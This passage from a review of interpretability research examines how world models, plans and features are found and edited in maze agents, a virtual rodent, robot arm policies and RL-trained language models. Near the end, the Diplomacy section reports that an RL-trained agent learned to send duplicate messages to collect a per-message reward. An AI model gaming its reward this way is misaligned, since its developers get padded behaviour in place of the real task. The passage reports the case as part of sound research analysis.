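Li and colleagues propose that limit cycles help explain why recurrent agents cope well with new levels. One reason they give is that similar routes correspond to similar cycles. They represented each route as a map of its surroundings and each cycle as its average hidden state, then correlated the distances between routes with the distances between cycles. The correlation was 0.95 for a Mamba network in mazes. In Jumper, it was 0.85 for a Mamba network and 0.75 for a GRU.

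As a control, they generated random hidden states that would produce the same actions. These random states matched the routes in only about three dimensions, while the trained networks' states matched them in at least ten. But they drew each random state separately, without passing any observations through a recurrent network. An untrained network running on the same observations would be a better control, because similar routes produce similar observations.

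Li and colleagues found stronger evidence by editing the hidden state of a GRU agent in mazes. An agent starting with an empty memory typically needs about 250 steps to settle on a good route. When they gave it a hidden state from a cycle it had already reached in that maze, it needed only about 50. The advantage remained when they randomised all but the dimensions that best matched the routes, and it disappeared when they randomised only those dimensions.

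The hidden state contains usable information about the solution to a particular maze, and the researchers have identified where most of it lies. They haven't shown that the cycles cause the agent to do well in new mazes. An agent that repeated a bad route would also produce a cycle, and one whose hidden state lost the effects of disturbances too quickly would also lose information about the maze. Researchers could test the explanation by training many agents with different degrees of stability and checking whether the more stable ones solve more new mazes.

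### A virtual rat and recordings from real ones

Simulated bodies also let researchers compare an agent with an animal that makes the same movements. *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated rodent for studying motor control. A later review, *Embodied sensorimotor control*, notes that the activity of the rodent's networks rotated through state space during behaviour. In *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues trained a new version to imitate real rats.

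Researchers filmed freely moving rats with six cameras while recording from neurons in the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum, which are both involved in movement. An artificial neural network received the rat's movements over the next 20 to 200 milliseconds, together with the current state of a simulated body. It had to produce torques at 38 points on the body to make it follow those movements. Engineers call this an inverse dynamics model, since it works back from a desired movement to the forces that produce it. The Harvard Gazette (2024) gives the example of reaching for a cup, where the brain has to turn an intended path of the arm into motor commands.

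The network also imitated movements it had not trained on, so the researchers could run it on 607 hours of recorded behaviour. They used statistical models to predict the firing of each neuron, either from the network's activations or from measured features of the rat's movement, such as its posture or the forces on its joints. The network's activations gave better predictions for most neurons. They also more closely matched how the overall pattern of neural activity differed between behaviours such as walking, rearing and grooming.

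*Author Correction* (2025) reports that a bug in the code that processed the recordings had excluded many usable neurons. Fixing it raised the number of neurons from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex, and the conclusions stayed the same.

Training the network on a body with the wrong mass, or with a head that was too heavy or too light, often made it worse at both imitating the rat and predicting its neural activity. None of the networks trained for other tasks, such as predicting how the body will move after a given command, predicted that activity better than the inverse dynamics model. The match therefore seems to depend on learning to control a realistic body, not just on using a large network.

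The results fit the idea that these brain regions help compute inverse dynamics, but Aldarondo and colleagues note that the same activity could also support learning or other control functions. They expect that some combination of measured movement features could predict the neurons' activity equally well. The network computes such a combination when it transforms desired movements into the forces needed to produce them.

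*Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* found a similar pattern in monkeys. Researchers trained recurrent networks to reproduce the muscle activity of pedalling monkeys. The networks' internal activity predicted the activity of neurons in the motor cortex better than the muscle activity did. This makes it more likely that such matches reflect general requirements for controlling movement.

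A match in activity can't establish that a network and a brain work by the same mechanism. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes systems with the same average trajectories but different underlying dynamics. The grid-cell dispute showed that a network's resemblance to neurons can depend on which training target the researcher chooses. In the virtual rodent, several network designs gave broadly similar results, so researchers can't tell from the match which design is closest to a rat's brain.

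Disturbing a system provides evidence that recordings alone can't. Aldarondo and colleagues did this in simulation. Their network adds random variation to its internal signals and adjusts the amount to suit the behaviour. When they made the variation equal in all dimensions, or swapped high and low variation, the virtual rodent imitated less accurately and failed more often. This shows that the network's performance depends on the pattern of variation. To test whether the same is true of the rat, they would need to make a comparable change in its brain and see whether its movements go wrong in the way the network predicts.

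## Whether a capable agent must contain a model of its world

All the findings so far come from studying particular agents, but some researchers have tried to prove what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its network looks like. People often summarize a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby as showing that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state. It proves a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves an earlier theorem about agents that cope with many changes to their environment.

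### The assumptions and the error bound

A world model in this sense is a set of transition probabilities. P_ss′(a), or P for short, is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. If the floor of the lamp room were slippery, for example, a step east might reach the next square with probability 0.7.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities never change, the agent always observes the complete state, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

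Goals consist of sub-goals, each of which requires a certain state or action now, at the next step or eventually. Sub-goals can follow one another in a fixed order, and the length of the longest such sequence is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer.

The agent receives the goal as an input, along with the history so far, and always responds to the same input with the same action. For every goal of depth *n* or less, it must come reasonably close to the best possible agent:

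P(agent achieves goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves goal)

Here δ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent achieves a goal 40 per cent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.5 must achieve it at least 20 per cent of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of any such agent determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

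|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An experimenter can compute the estimate from the agent's choices, without access to its activations or weights. For any failure rate below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth grows.

### Finding where the choice switches

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the agent in the slippery lamp room has to try stepping east from the same square ten times, returning to it between attempts. It achieves its goal if it first steps north and at most *k* of the ten attempts succeed, or if it first steps south and more than *k* succeed. The agent can't influence how many attempts succeed, so its best strategy is to choose the likelier bet, and its first action reveals its choice.

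With a success probability of 0.7, the binomial distribution gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best bet | Bets allowed at a failure rate of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | More than 5 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | More than 6 | Either |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | At most 7 | Either |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | At most 8 | At most 8 |

The experimenter raises *k* from zero and notes the value at which the agent first bets on "at most". The best possible agent switches at 7, and dividing that by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.7. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose any bet that is at least half as likely as the better one, so it can switch at 6, 7 or 8, which gives an estimate of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. With a failure rate below about 0.38, the agent must switch at 7.

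Ten attempts correspond to a goal depth of 21, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the opening step adds one more. At that depth, the printed bound allows an error of up to 0.205, about twice the largest error possible in this example. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 at the same failure rate would require a depth of 8,401, or 4,200 attempts.

Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome recovers all the transition probabilities. The proof uses only about *n* goals for each combination, so the result still holds if the agent fails most of the others.

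### Agents that pursue only immediate goals

A companion theorem shows that if an agent's goals all concern the next state, its policy places no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is optimal. For example, if the goal is to be one square further east after the next step, the agent's choice shows which action is most likely to work, but not whether that action works 90 per cent of the time or 9 per cent.

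To prove this, Richens and colleagues consider a world in which all actions have the same effects. Every choice is optimal there, so any choices are compatible with such a world, whatever its probabilities are. The choices still contain some information, because if an optimal agent steps east, no other action was better. The theorem rules out inferring limits on individual probabilities from the agent's choices, but it doesn't rule out inferring how actions compare.

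### Experiments on agents with a known model

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents were model-based, and each estimated the transition probabilities from a random walk of 500 to 10,000 steps and planned with those estimates. The procedure used only the agent's choices. The table shows the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each length of walk.

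| Steps of experience | Goal depth 10 | Goal depth 50 | Goal depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduce the error at first, but it soon stops falling. Errors in the agents' own models probably set this limit. A walk of 10,000 steps gives about 100 observations for each pair of state and action, which would leave an average error of about 0.03 in an agent's estimate of an outcome with a probability of 0.2. The procedure therefore seems to recover the model the agent plans with, including its mistakes.

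Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption about the failure rate. The procedure worked anyway because the average failure rate was low. This is encouraging for practical use, but the experiment can't show that model-free agents contain world models, because the researchers had given these agents one.

The simpler procedure also has the agent choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the probability of 50 successes in a row is below one in a quadrillion. An experimenter could calculate the failure rate on such a goal but could never measure it by watching the agent.

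### A model implied by choices

The theorem is about the information in a policy, and different mechanisms can produce the same policy. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, with ten bets for each. Someone who knew the probabilities could write down the right first action for every bet in a table of 20,000 entries. An agent that looked up its first action in the table and then wandered until it had made its ten attempts would pass the test. Anyone could recover the probabilities from its choices, although the agent never predicts anything.

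A table covering every possible goal would be impossibly large because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. A network of ordinary size that handled them all would probably have to compute its answers from something like the probabilities. This is a reasonable argument for an internal model, but it depends on the network's size, which the theorem does not specify.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether the agent uses the model, for instance to plan. But they argue that the agent's activations must encode the model, because the policy is a function of those activations. This is true only in a weak sense. When the network chooses between the two bets for *k* = 7, its activations only need enough information to pick "at most". The experimenter gets the value 0.7 by combining the answers for many values of *k*, so a probe on the activations for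 one goal might not find it. The conference version is titled *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), but "contain" is closer to what the theorem proves than "need".

Evidence from inside a network supports a different kind of claim, and the theorem can't replace it because the recovered model depends only on the policy. The case for a partial transition model in the Sokoban network rests on kernels that researchers read and edited, and the blind agents' floor plans came from their hidden states.

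Recovering a model from an agent's choices requires no labelled activations and avoids the risk that a trained probe has learned the information itself instead of finding it in the agent. But it can miss knowledge that a probe would find, because an agent with an accurate model and a poor planner may fail at too many goals for the theorem to apply.

### How many trained agents qualify

None of the game-playing and navigating agents in the earlier sections clearly meets the assumptions. In Sokoban, some pushes can't be undone, so the agent can't reach every state in a level from every other. Chess has the same problem because captured pieces don't return. The blind agents accept different destinations, but they don't observe the whole house. More importantly, most of these agents pursue one fixed goal and have no input for specifying a new one, let alone a sequence of twenty.

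A policy for one goal reveals much less about the world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that an optimal policy for a single reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, far too few to specify hundreds of probabilities precisely.

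Some existing agents follow sequences of instructions written in the same logical language as the theorem's goals, and Richens and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to them. It is doubtful, though, that any agent could keep its failure rate low on every goal. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any failure rate below 1, an agent that is not optimal and chooses actions using only the current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. This is consistent with the original theorem, which assumes a limit on the failure rate only up to a fixed depth and allows the agent to use its history.

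Lu and colleagues propose checking one transition at a time. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at transitions that passed their check, and the agent reached them by nearly optimal routes. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that failed, the agent often got stuck in loops. Their check requires the true transition probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's implied model is accurate but can't discover an unknown probability. They also prove that when an agent performs badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour could mistake that model for the agent's knowledge of the real world.

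### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below 0.5. The limit matters because an agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always achieves at least half of what the better bet would, so it satisfies a failure rate of 0.5 without knowing anything about the floor. The deterministic agent in the example still had to switch between 6 and 8 at that rate. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also allows random choices and replaces the worst failure rate with an average one, which is closer to what the experiments measured.

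The second extension covers agents that don't observe the complete state. It implies that an agent that met the failure rate would have to know the transition probabilities even if every state looked the same to it. Cifuentes explains that the goals have no deadline, so an agent moving at random will eventually make all the required attempts. Its only decision is which bet to choose at the start. It may even achieve a goal without being able to tell.

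This suggests that the theorem is less about skilful action over long horizons than it seems. The goals are deep, but the agent only has to judge odds and doesn't need to be good at navigating. Cifuentes notes that the extension might be false if there were a penalty for taking too long. An agent could also be optimal without knowing the underlying probabilities if the goals concerned what it observes instead of the hidden states.

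### Partial models when observations are withheld

An agent with a single task may need to predict only part of its world. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) trained agents with "observational dropout", which meant the agents received a real observation at only some of the time steps. At the others, a second network generated a substitute from the previous observation and action. Training adjusted both networks to earn more reward and never penalised wrong predictions.

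In one task, the agent has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. It still managed this when it saw only 10 per cent of the real observations, and about half the time when it saw 5 per cent. Freeman and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside the second network's predictions and tested them on the real task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. This worked best when the original agents had seen very few real observations. Agents that saw more didn't need predictions, and their second network never learned to make them.

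The resulting models were wrong in ways that did little harm. In one, the pole balanced at a slant. In a grid world with apples to collect and fires to avoid, a typical model predicted the next view well when the agent moved down or right, but not when it moved up or left. Freeman and colleagues also show that a controller designed for a randomly chosen, incorrect model can often keep an already upright pole balanced in the real environment.

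These results are compatible with the theorem, because none of the agents had to pursue a wide range of goals. They also provide evidence of a kind that the theorem can't provide, since the model is a separate network whose outputs the policy receives as input. But the researchers built in that structure, so the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary agent would develop a model. The separate network also doesn't have to make real predictions. In the grid world, versions without a convolutional layout produced outputs that the policy could use but nobody could interpret.

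### World models extracted from value estimates

The best evidence that model-free training can capture the dynamics of an environment comes from Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. They studied agents that learn Q-values, estimates of the return that follows each action. For a goal *g*, accurate Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q_g(s, a) = Σ_s′ P_ss′(a) · [ r_g(s′) + γV_g(s′) ]

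Here r_g is the reward for reaching the next state and V_g is the expected return from that state. Q-learning finds values that fit the environment's transitions. Letcher and colleagues reverse this by keeping a trained agent's values fixed and searching for transition probabilities that fit them.

One goal may not be enough to recover a model of the environment from an agent's values. If the only reward in a maze is at the exit and γ is 0.9, every square three steps from the exit has a value of about 0.73, so the values don't show which of these squares an action leads to. Each additional goal adds an equation, and goals in different places can give these squares different values. For environments with random transitions, the general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states.

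In practice, far fewer goals were enough in some continuous environments. Letcher and colleagues trained agents to move the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The models extracted from these agents predicted the arm's movements with a normalised squared error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside these models were nearly optimal at reaching unseen goals, including a target joint speed, even though the original agents had been trained only on positions.

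Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents to drive a car up a hill, one on position goals and the other on speed goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. But the two models may make nearly the same mistakes because of something they share, such as the network design or the extraction method.

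The method requires Q-values, which the Sokoban agent doesn't learn, and the theory behind it doesn't cover partly hidden environments. It also uses only a network's outputs, so it can't show where the network stores information about the dynamics. A network can also contain information without using it. The arm agents' values contained enough information to reach a target speed, but reaching it took a separate extraction procedure and a newly trained policy.

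## Whether the methods work on robot policies and language models

Most of the networks in the earlier sections are small, and many keep their activations in a grid that matches a board or a maze. OpenVLA, a robot policy that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements, has 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times as many as the cheese-seeking maze network. It is a transformer, and each layer outputs a long vector for every patch of the image and every piece of the instruction. An image patch doesn't correspond to a fixed place in the room. Single numbers in the vector also rarely have a clear meaning, which *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) attributes to superposition. The network represents far more quantities than the vector has numbers, so it spreads each quantity over several numbers, and each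 number mixes parts of many quantities.

Researchers also have less to check their readings against than in a simulated maze. For a real robot arm, Ahmed and colleagues had to derive labels such as "pot grasped" from joint sensors and the outlines of objects in camera images. No program stores the correct labels for what a language model computes halfway through a maths problem.

### Sparse autoencoders on small agents

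Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to deal with superposition, and they have tried them on agents small enough to examine closely. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024) applies one to a deep Q-network that plays the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man. The network has fewer than 880,000 parameters, and the autoencoder has 2,048 features for the 512 units of the network's last hidden layer.

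About 80 per cent of the autoencoder's features were never active in 1,000 test games. The autoencoder uses 50 features for each frame, so the remaining 410 or so must be active on about 12 per cent of frames on average. DuPlessie considers features that are active on more than 10 per cent of frames unlikely to be interpretable, although many of the remaining features are active less often than that.

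One readable feature is active when Ms. Pac-Man moves left along the bottom of the screen, and it favours continuing or turning up over turning back. Another is active when the player is losing the last life. Detecting this probably helped during training, because a Q-network has to estimate future reward and there is none after the last life. DuPlessie disagrees, arguing that the network gained nothing from learning this because the game ignores the joystick at that point.

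*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to work out a rule the researchers already know. In the Game of Hidden Rules, the agent puts nine objects into four buckets, and a hidden rule determines which bucket accepts which shape. One of two rules applies in each episode. The two rules assign every shape to different buckets, so a single accepted or rejected move reveals which one applies. The agent is a six-layer transformer trained first to imitate moves generated by a program and then by reinforcement learning. With its weights frozen, it often tries a move that fits one rule and switches to the other rule if the move is rejected.

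The researchers labelled each decision with the shape and the bucket the agent chose, which gave eight concepts. For each concept, they selected every feature that matched it in at least 80 per cent of the decisions where the feature was active. At least one of the features selected for a shape was active in 78.5 per cent of the decisions involving that shape. For buckets, the figure was 100 per cent. But when any of the features selected for a bucket was active, the agent chose that bucket only 51.3 per cent of the time. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, at least one of each bucket's selected features is active in about half of all decisions.

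The eight concepts also describe the agent's own action, and training pushed the autoencoder to keep information that predicts this action. High recall is therefore unsurprising and doesn't show that the network represents the hidden rule. Stronger evidence comes from one feature that is active at the start of episodes when the agent puts a circle in bucket 1. This move succeeds about half the time, as expected if the agent is testing one possible rule.

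Neither DuPlessie nor Tan and colleagues report what share of features matches a human concept. They also didn't edit features during play, so their results show what can be decoded but not whether the features affect behavior.

### Steering a robot arm

OpenVLA and π0-FAST are vision-language-action models, which are first trained on images and text from the internet, then on recordings of robots doing tasks. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025), which reports steering both models, describes the second stage as imitation of expert movements. Both therefore learned to act by imitation and not from reward. Results about such policies can show whether the methods work on large networks that act, but not what reinforcement learning produces.

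The method uses the feed-forward step of each transformer layer, which adds up fixed vectors:

output = Σ_i a_i(x) · w_i

Here a_i is the activation of unit i, and w_i is a vector of weights. Häon and colleagues named each vector by applying the equivalent of a logit lens and reading the most probable words. Vectors with a recognisable theme were about as common after robot training as before, even though the trained policy outputs only movement codes. They then held a group of units whose vectors had related words, such as words for slowness, at a fixed activation while the policy ran.

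In simulation, researchers compared setting "fast" units with setting "slow" units in OpenVLA on ten long tasks. The arm moved 27.73 per cent further on average with the "fast" units. The standardised effect ranged from −0.09 to 1.42 across settings, so the result depends heavily on how many units the researchers set and how strongly.

The tests on a real arm had better baselines. The arm, controlled by π0-FAST, carried a toy penguin to a basket or a toy seal to a plate, with ten runs per condition. Steering with "low" units produced the lowest paths, and steering with "slow" units produced the smallest movements. Random units made little difference, and adding a word such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering. Only two of the four concepts worked, since "high" and "fast" units left the behaviour close to normal. The speed test also can't show how a slowed arm would behave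 over a whole task, because the arm always carried out the unsteered policy's action while the steered versions' actions were only recorded.

### Features that predict the future

*Beyond Task Success* (Mai, Zhu and Do, 2026) looked for features related to what happens later in a task. It compared three direct policies with four world-action models, which also learn to predict future images or states. All seven performed simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, but LingBot-VA ran on only one of LIBERO's four sets of tasks.

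The researchers trained autoencoders on each policy and sorted the features into three kinds. Memorised features are active in only a few episodes or scenes, reactive features describe the current situation, and predictive features relate to later states or actions. People labelled a sample, and a classifier labelled the rest using seven measurements. The table shows features from the activations for the current image. The last column is the average distance the robot moved objects it should have left alone.

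| Policy | Use of prediction | Tasks completed | Memorised | Predictive | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | Before acting | 98.0% | 10.3% | 17.0% | 0.157 |
| VLA-JEPA | In training only | 97.1% | 76.0% | 13.2% | 0.030 |
| FastWAM | In training only | 95.3% | 25.2% | 4.0% | 0.212 |
| Cosmos Policy | Together with the action | 98.0% | 83.7% | 2.7% | 0.011 |
| π0.5 | None | 96.6% | 64.1% | 1.2% | 0.211 |
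| π0 | None | 66.9% | 67.4% | 0.8% | 0.225 |
| X-VLA | None | 95.8% | 99.4% | 0.3% | 0.220 |

The predictive share rises to 53.2 per cent in LingBot-VA's activations for the future it predicts. Mai and colleagues suggest that predictive features help explain why world-action models handle objects better. The table supports this only weakly, because Cosmos Policy disturbed other objects least but has the lowest predictive share of the four world-action models.

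A feature can also be labelled "predictive" too easily. One of the seven measurements compares a feature's direction with later activations. If a scene changes slowly, a feature that describes the present will score well on it, much as the foraging agents' positions were predictable without any plan. Percentages can also mislead. In the activations for actions, 59.8 per cent of VLA-JEPA's 92 live features are predictive, which is about 55 features, while the 1.2 per cent for π0.5 in the table is about 61. Mai and colleagues call their evidence associative rather than causal.

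### Named features and failure alarms

According to Ahmed and colleagues, an earlier autoencoder study by Swann and colleagues found that most features in robot policies were memorised. At most one in ten was general, and in OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were. Ahmed and colleagues think this is partly because Swann's team averaged the vectors for a whole frame before training the autoencoder. Ahmed's team trained theirs on each vector separately.

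The researchers also fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closes next". A feature kept its name only if, in new episodes, the concept was true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature was active. For OpenVLA, these episodes included a task the researchers had not used before. Some features passed this test, but single neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an untrained copy of the policy produced no valid names. In two other policies, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA, single activations also matched some movements, so the autoencoder's advantage there was mainly in describing the state of the scene.

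To test the features for movements, the researchers held one feature at a high value while the simulated robot acted. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 movements, raising the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Random activation directions had little effect. In π0.5, the arm moved along the right axis but in the opposite direction. Raising the feature for movement in one direction cut the share of steps in that direction from 36 to 6 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for random features. Ahmed and colleagues found the same reversal for every activation direction that predicted the movement, including those of trained probes. A feature can therefore predict a movement accurately even though raising it makes the robot move the opposite way.

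The researchers then used the named features to detect failing attempts, and compared this detector with one that used all the activations. The score below is the probability that a detector rates a failed attempt as more suspicious than a successful one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Policy and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 |
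| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| π0.5, real arm with a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| π0.5, real arm with cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Named features detect failures about as well as all the activations do. On the simulated π0.5 tasks, they also reduced false alarms from 6 to 3 per cent of successful attempts. The results on the real arm are too uncertain to rule out chance performance, partly because an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds.

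The method is much better at detecting failures than at explaining them, even though its named concepts should also help show what went wrong. A language model turned each alarm into a short explanation, but it identified the type of failure in only 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA and 3 of 8 for the stove. A mechanical rule applied to the same record did about as well in simulation. Ahmed and colleagues blame the list of concepts, which covers too few stages of the tasks.

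### A partner's intent in corridors and kitchens

The Sokoban methods have also had problems with agents trained by reinforcement learning. The 2026 post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to extend the work of Bush and colleagues to pairs of agents. Two agents in a nine-by-seven grid have to reach separate goals through three corridors without colliding, and neither knows the other's goal. The network is a modified DRC(3,3), so its hidden state has the shape of the grid.

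A linear probe on one gridworld agent's hidden state predicted which corridor its partner would take. Its F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start, about the level of guessing, to 0.903 by the fifth step. By then the partner has been walking in plain view for several steps, so a probe on the visible board might also have done well, but the post doesn't report that comparison. The probe did not work for steering the agent. Adding its direction to the hidden state slightly changed the next action but not the route, and only the edit for the right-hand corridor had more effect than a random vector.

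The next test used ready-made agents for Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup. These agents compress the five-by-five board into 64 numbers before it reaches their memory. Pushing this memory towards the concept "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. It was unclear whether the edit had changed where the agent located a dish, who it registered as holding one, or something else.

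This failure to transfer is documented, but its cause is uncertain because the task and the network both changed. Decoding can work without a grid-shaped memory, since Wijmans and colleagues recovered rough floor plans from the blind agents' hidden states. Training a grid-shaped network on Overcooked, or a flat one in the corridors, would separate the two causes. The gridworld agents also shared one set of weights, so an agent might predict its partner's actions from what it would do itself. Training agents with separate weights would test that.

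### What reinforcement learning changes in a language model

The Sokoban agent started from random weights and learned through reinforcement learning, so explaining it means explaining everything it does. A language model can already write and calculate before reinforcement learning begins, so researchers usually study what that training changed. Even a complete account of those changes would leave most of the model's abilities unexplained.

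Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, compared 13 copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, saved as it trained on maths problems. Separate autoencoders would have produced features that don't correspond from one copy to the next. The researchers therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from all the copies, and measured how much each feature's average activation changed:

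Δ_f = ā_f(end) − ā_f(start)

About ten features changed substantially. The ones that strengthened mostly respond to arithmetic signs, line breaks and the marks around formulas, while the ones that weakened respond more to the content of the problem and to connecting words.

The model was rewarded only for correct answers inside a special marker. To separate format from reasoning, Du and colleagues counted correct answers with and without requiring the marker. They also steered the original model by adding the directions of the strengthened features.

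| Model | Correct and marked | Correct in any format | Answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original, steered | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues say that steering recovers around 80 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. In this table, it recovers slightly more than the whole gain in correct, marked answers, but most of that gain comes from formatting. The differences in the middle column are too small to distinguish from chance, so the experiment doesn't show that steering reproduces better reasoning.

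Longer training did improve reasoning. After another 2,000 steps, correct answers in any format rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. A related model got 29 problems wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained version solved each of these at least once in 64 attempts, so for these problems, training made existing solutions more likely instead of creating new ones.

The researchers also identified a set of features that seems to matter for arithmetic. Removing it from the trained model lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. But holding these features at a high value in the original model added only 6 percentage points, whereas reinforcement learning added about 34. The trained model keeps the features active as it writes, while in the original model they fade.

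The autoencoder fails to reproduce about half of the variation in the activations, so it could miss important changes. Deletion experiments on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were also inconclusive, although the same kinds of formatting features grew stronger in those models.

### Reading transcripts from Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a much larger model without examining its activations. They used reinforcement learning to train a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They then fed its transcripts to a different language model, Gemma 3, which already had autoencoders available. The autoencoders' features describe the text that Gemma processed, so the findings concern the agent's behaviour, the bottom rung of the ladder.

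They can still be useful. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. When a successful training run was compared with an unsuccessful one, a feature linked to the command for ending a phase of the game began to differ at step 6, while the rewards diverged only at step 9. Counting how often each agent used that command would presumably have revealed the difference just as early.

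Yan and colleagues grouped related features and tested whether a description of each group helped a language model tell early transcripts from late ones. The descriptions helped for 26 of 29 groups. With human volunteers, they improved accuracy for only 7 of 12 groups, and some made it worse, although experts had rated most such descriptions as clear and helpful. A description that sounds convincing may therefore be of little use in practice.

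The researchers also added ten of the descriptions to an untrained agent's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report a t-statistic of 2.91 with ten games in each condition, but the reported averages and spreads give about 2.06 for that number of games, just short of the usual threshold for significance. A value of 2.91 would fit twenty games in each condition. The experiment also can't show which of the ten descriptions helped.

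### What carries over to larger networks

The tools work on large networks with few changes. Researchers have decoded upcoming movements from robot policies and changed the direction an arm moved by editing one feature. The same experimental controls can also be used on large networks, and Ahmed and colleagues applied more of them than many studies of small agents did.

The kinds of hypothesis carry over less fully to robot policies. Features for a robot's next movement resemble the Sokoban network's next-action channels, but none of these robot studies decoded a multi-step route and then edited it to redirect the robot. The features that Mai and colleagues call predictive may be part of plans, but showing this would require an intervention that changes the predicted future and produces the matching action.

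None of these studies explains a behaviour from the weights as fully as the Sokoban work explains how a route grows and retreats from a dead end. Häon and colleagues come closest, because they named units from their output weights. Those weights show what a unit adds to the running total, but not what activates the unit or how later layers turn that addition into a movement. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. A manageable place to start would be explaining from the weights why a feature in π0.5 that predicts movement in one direction pushes the arm in the other.
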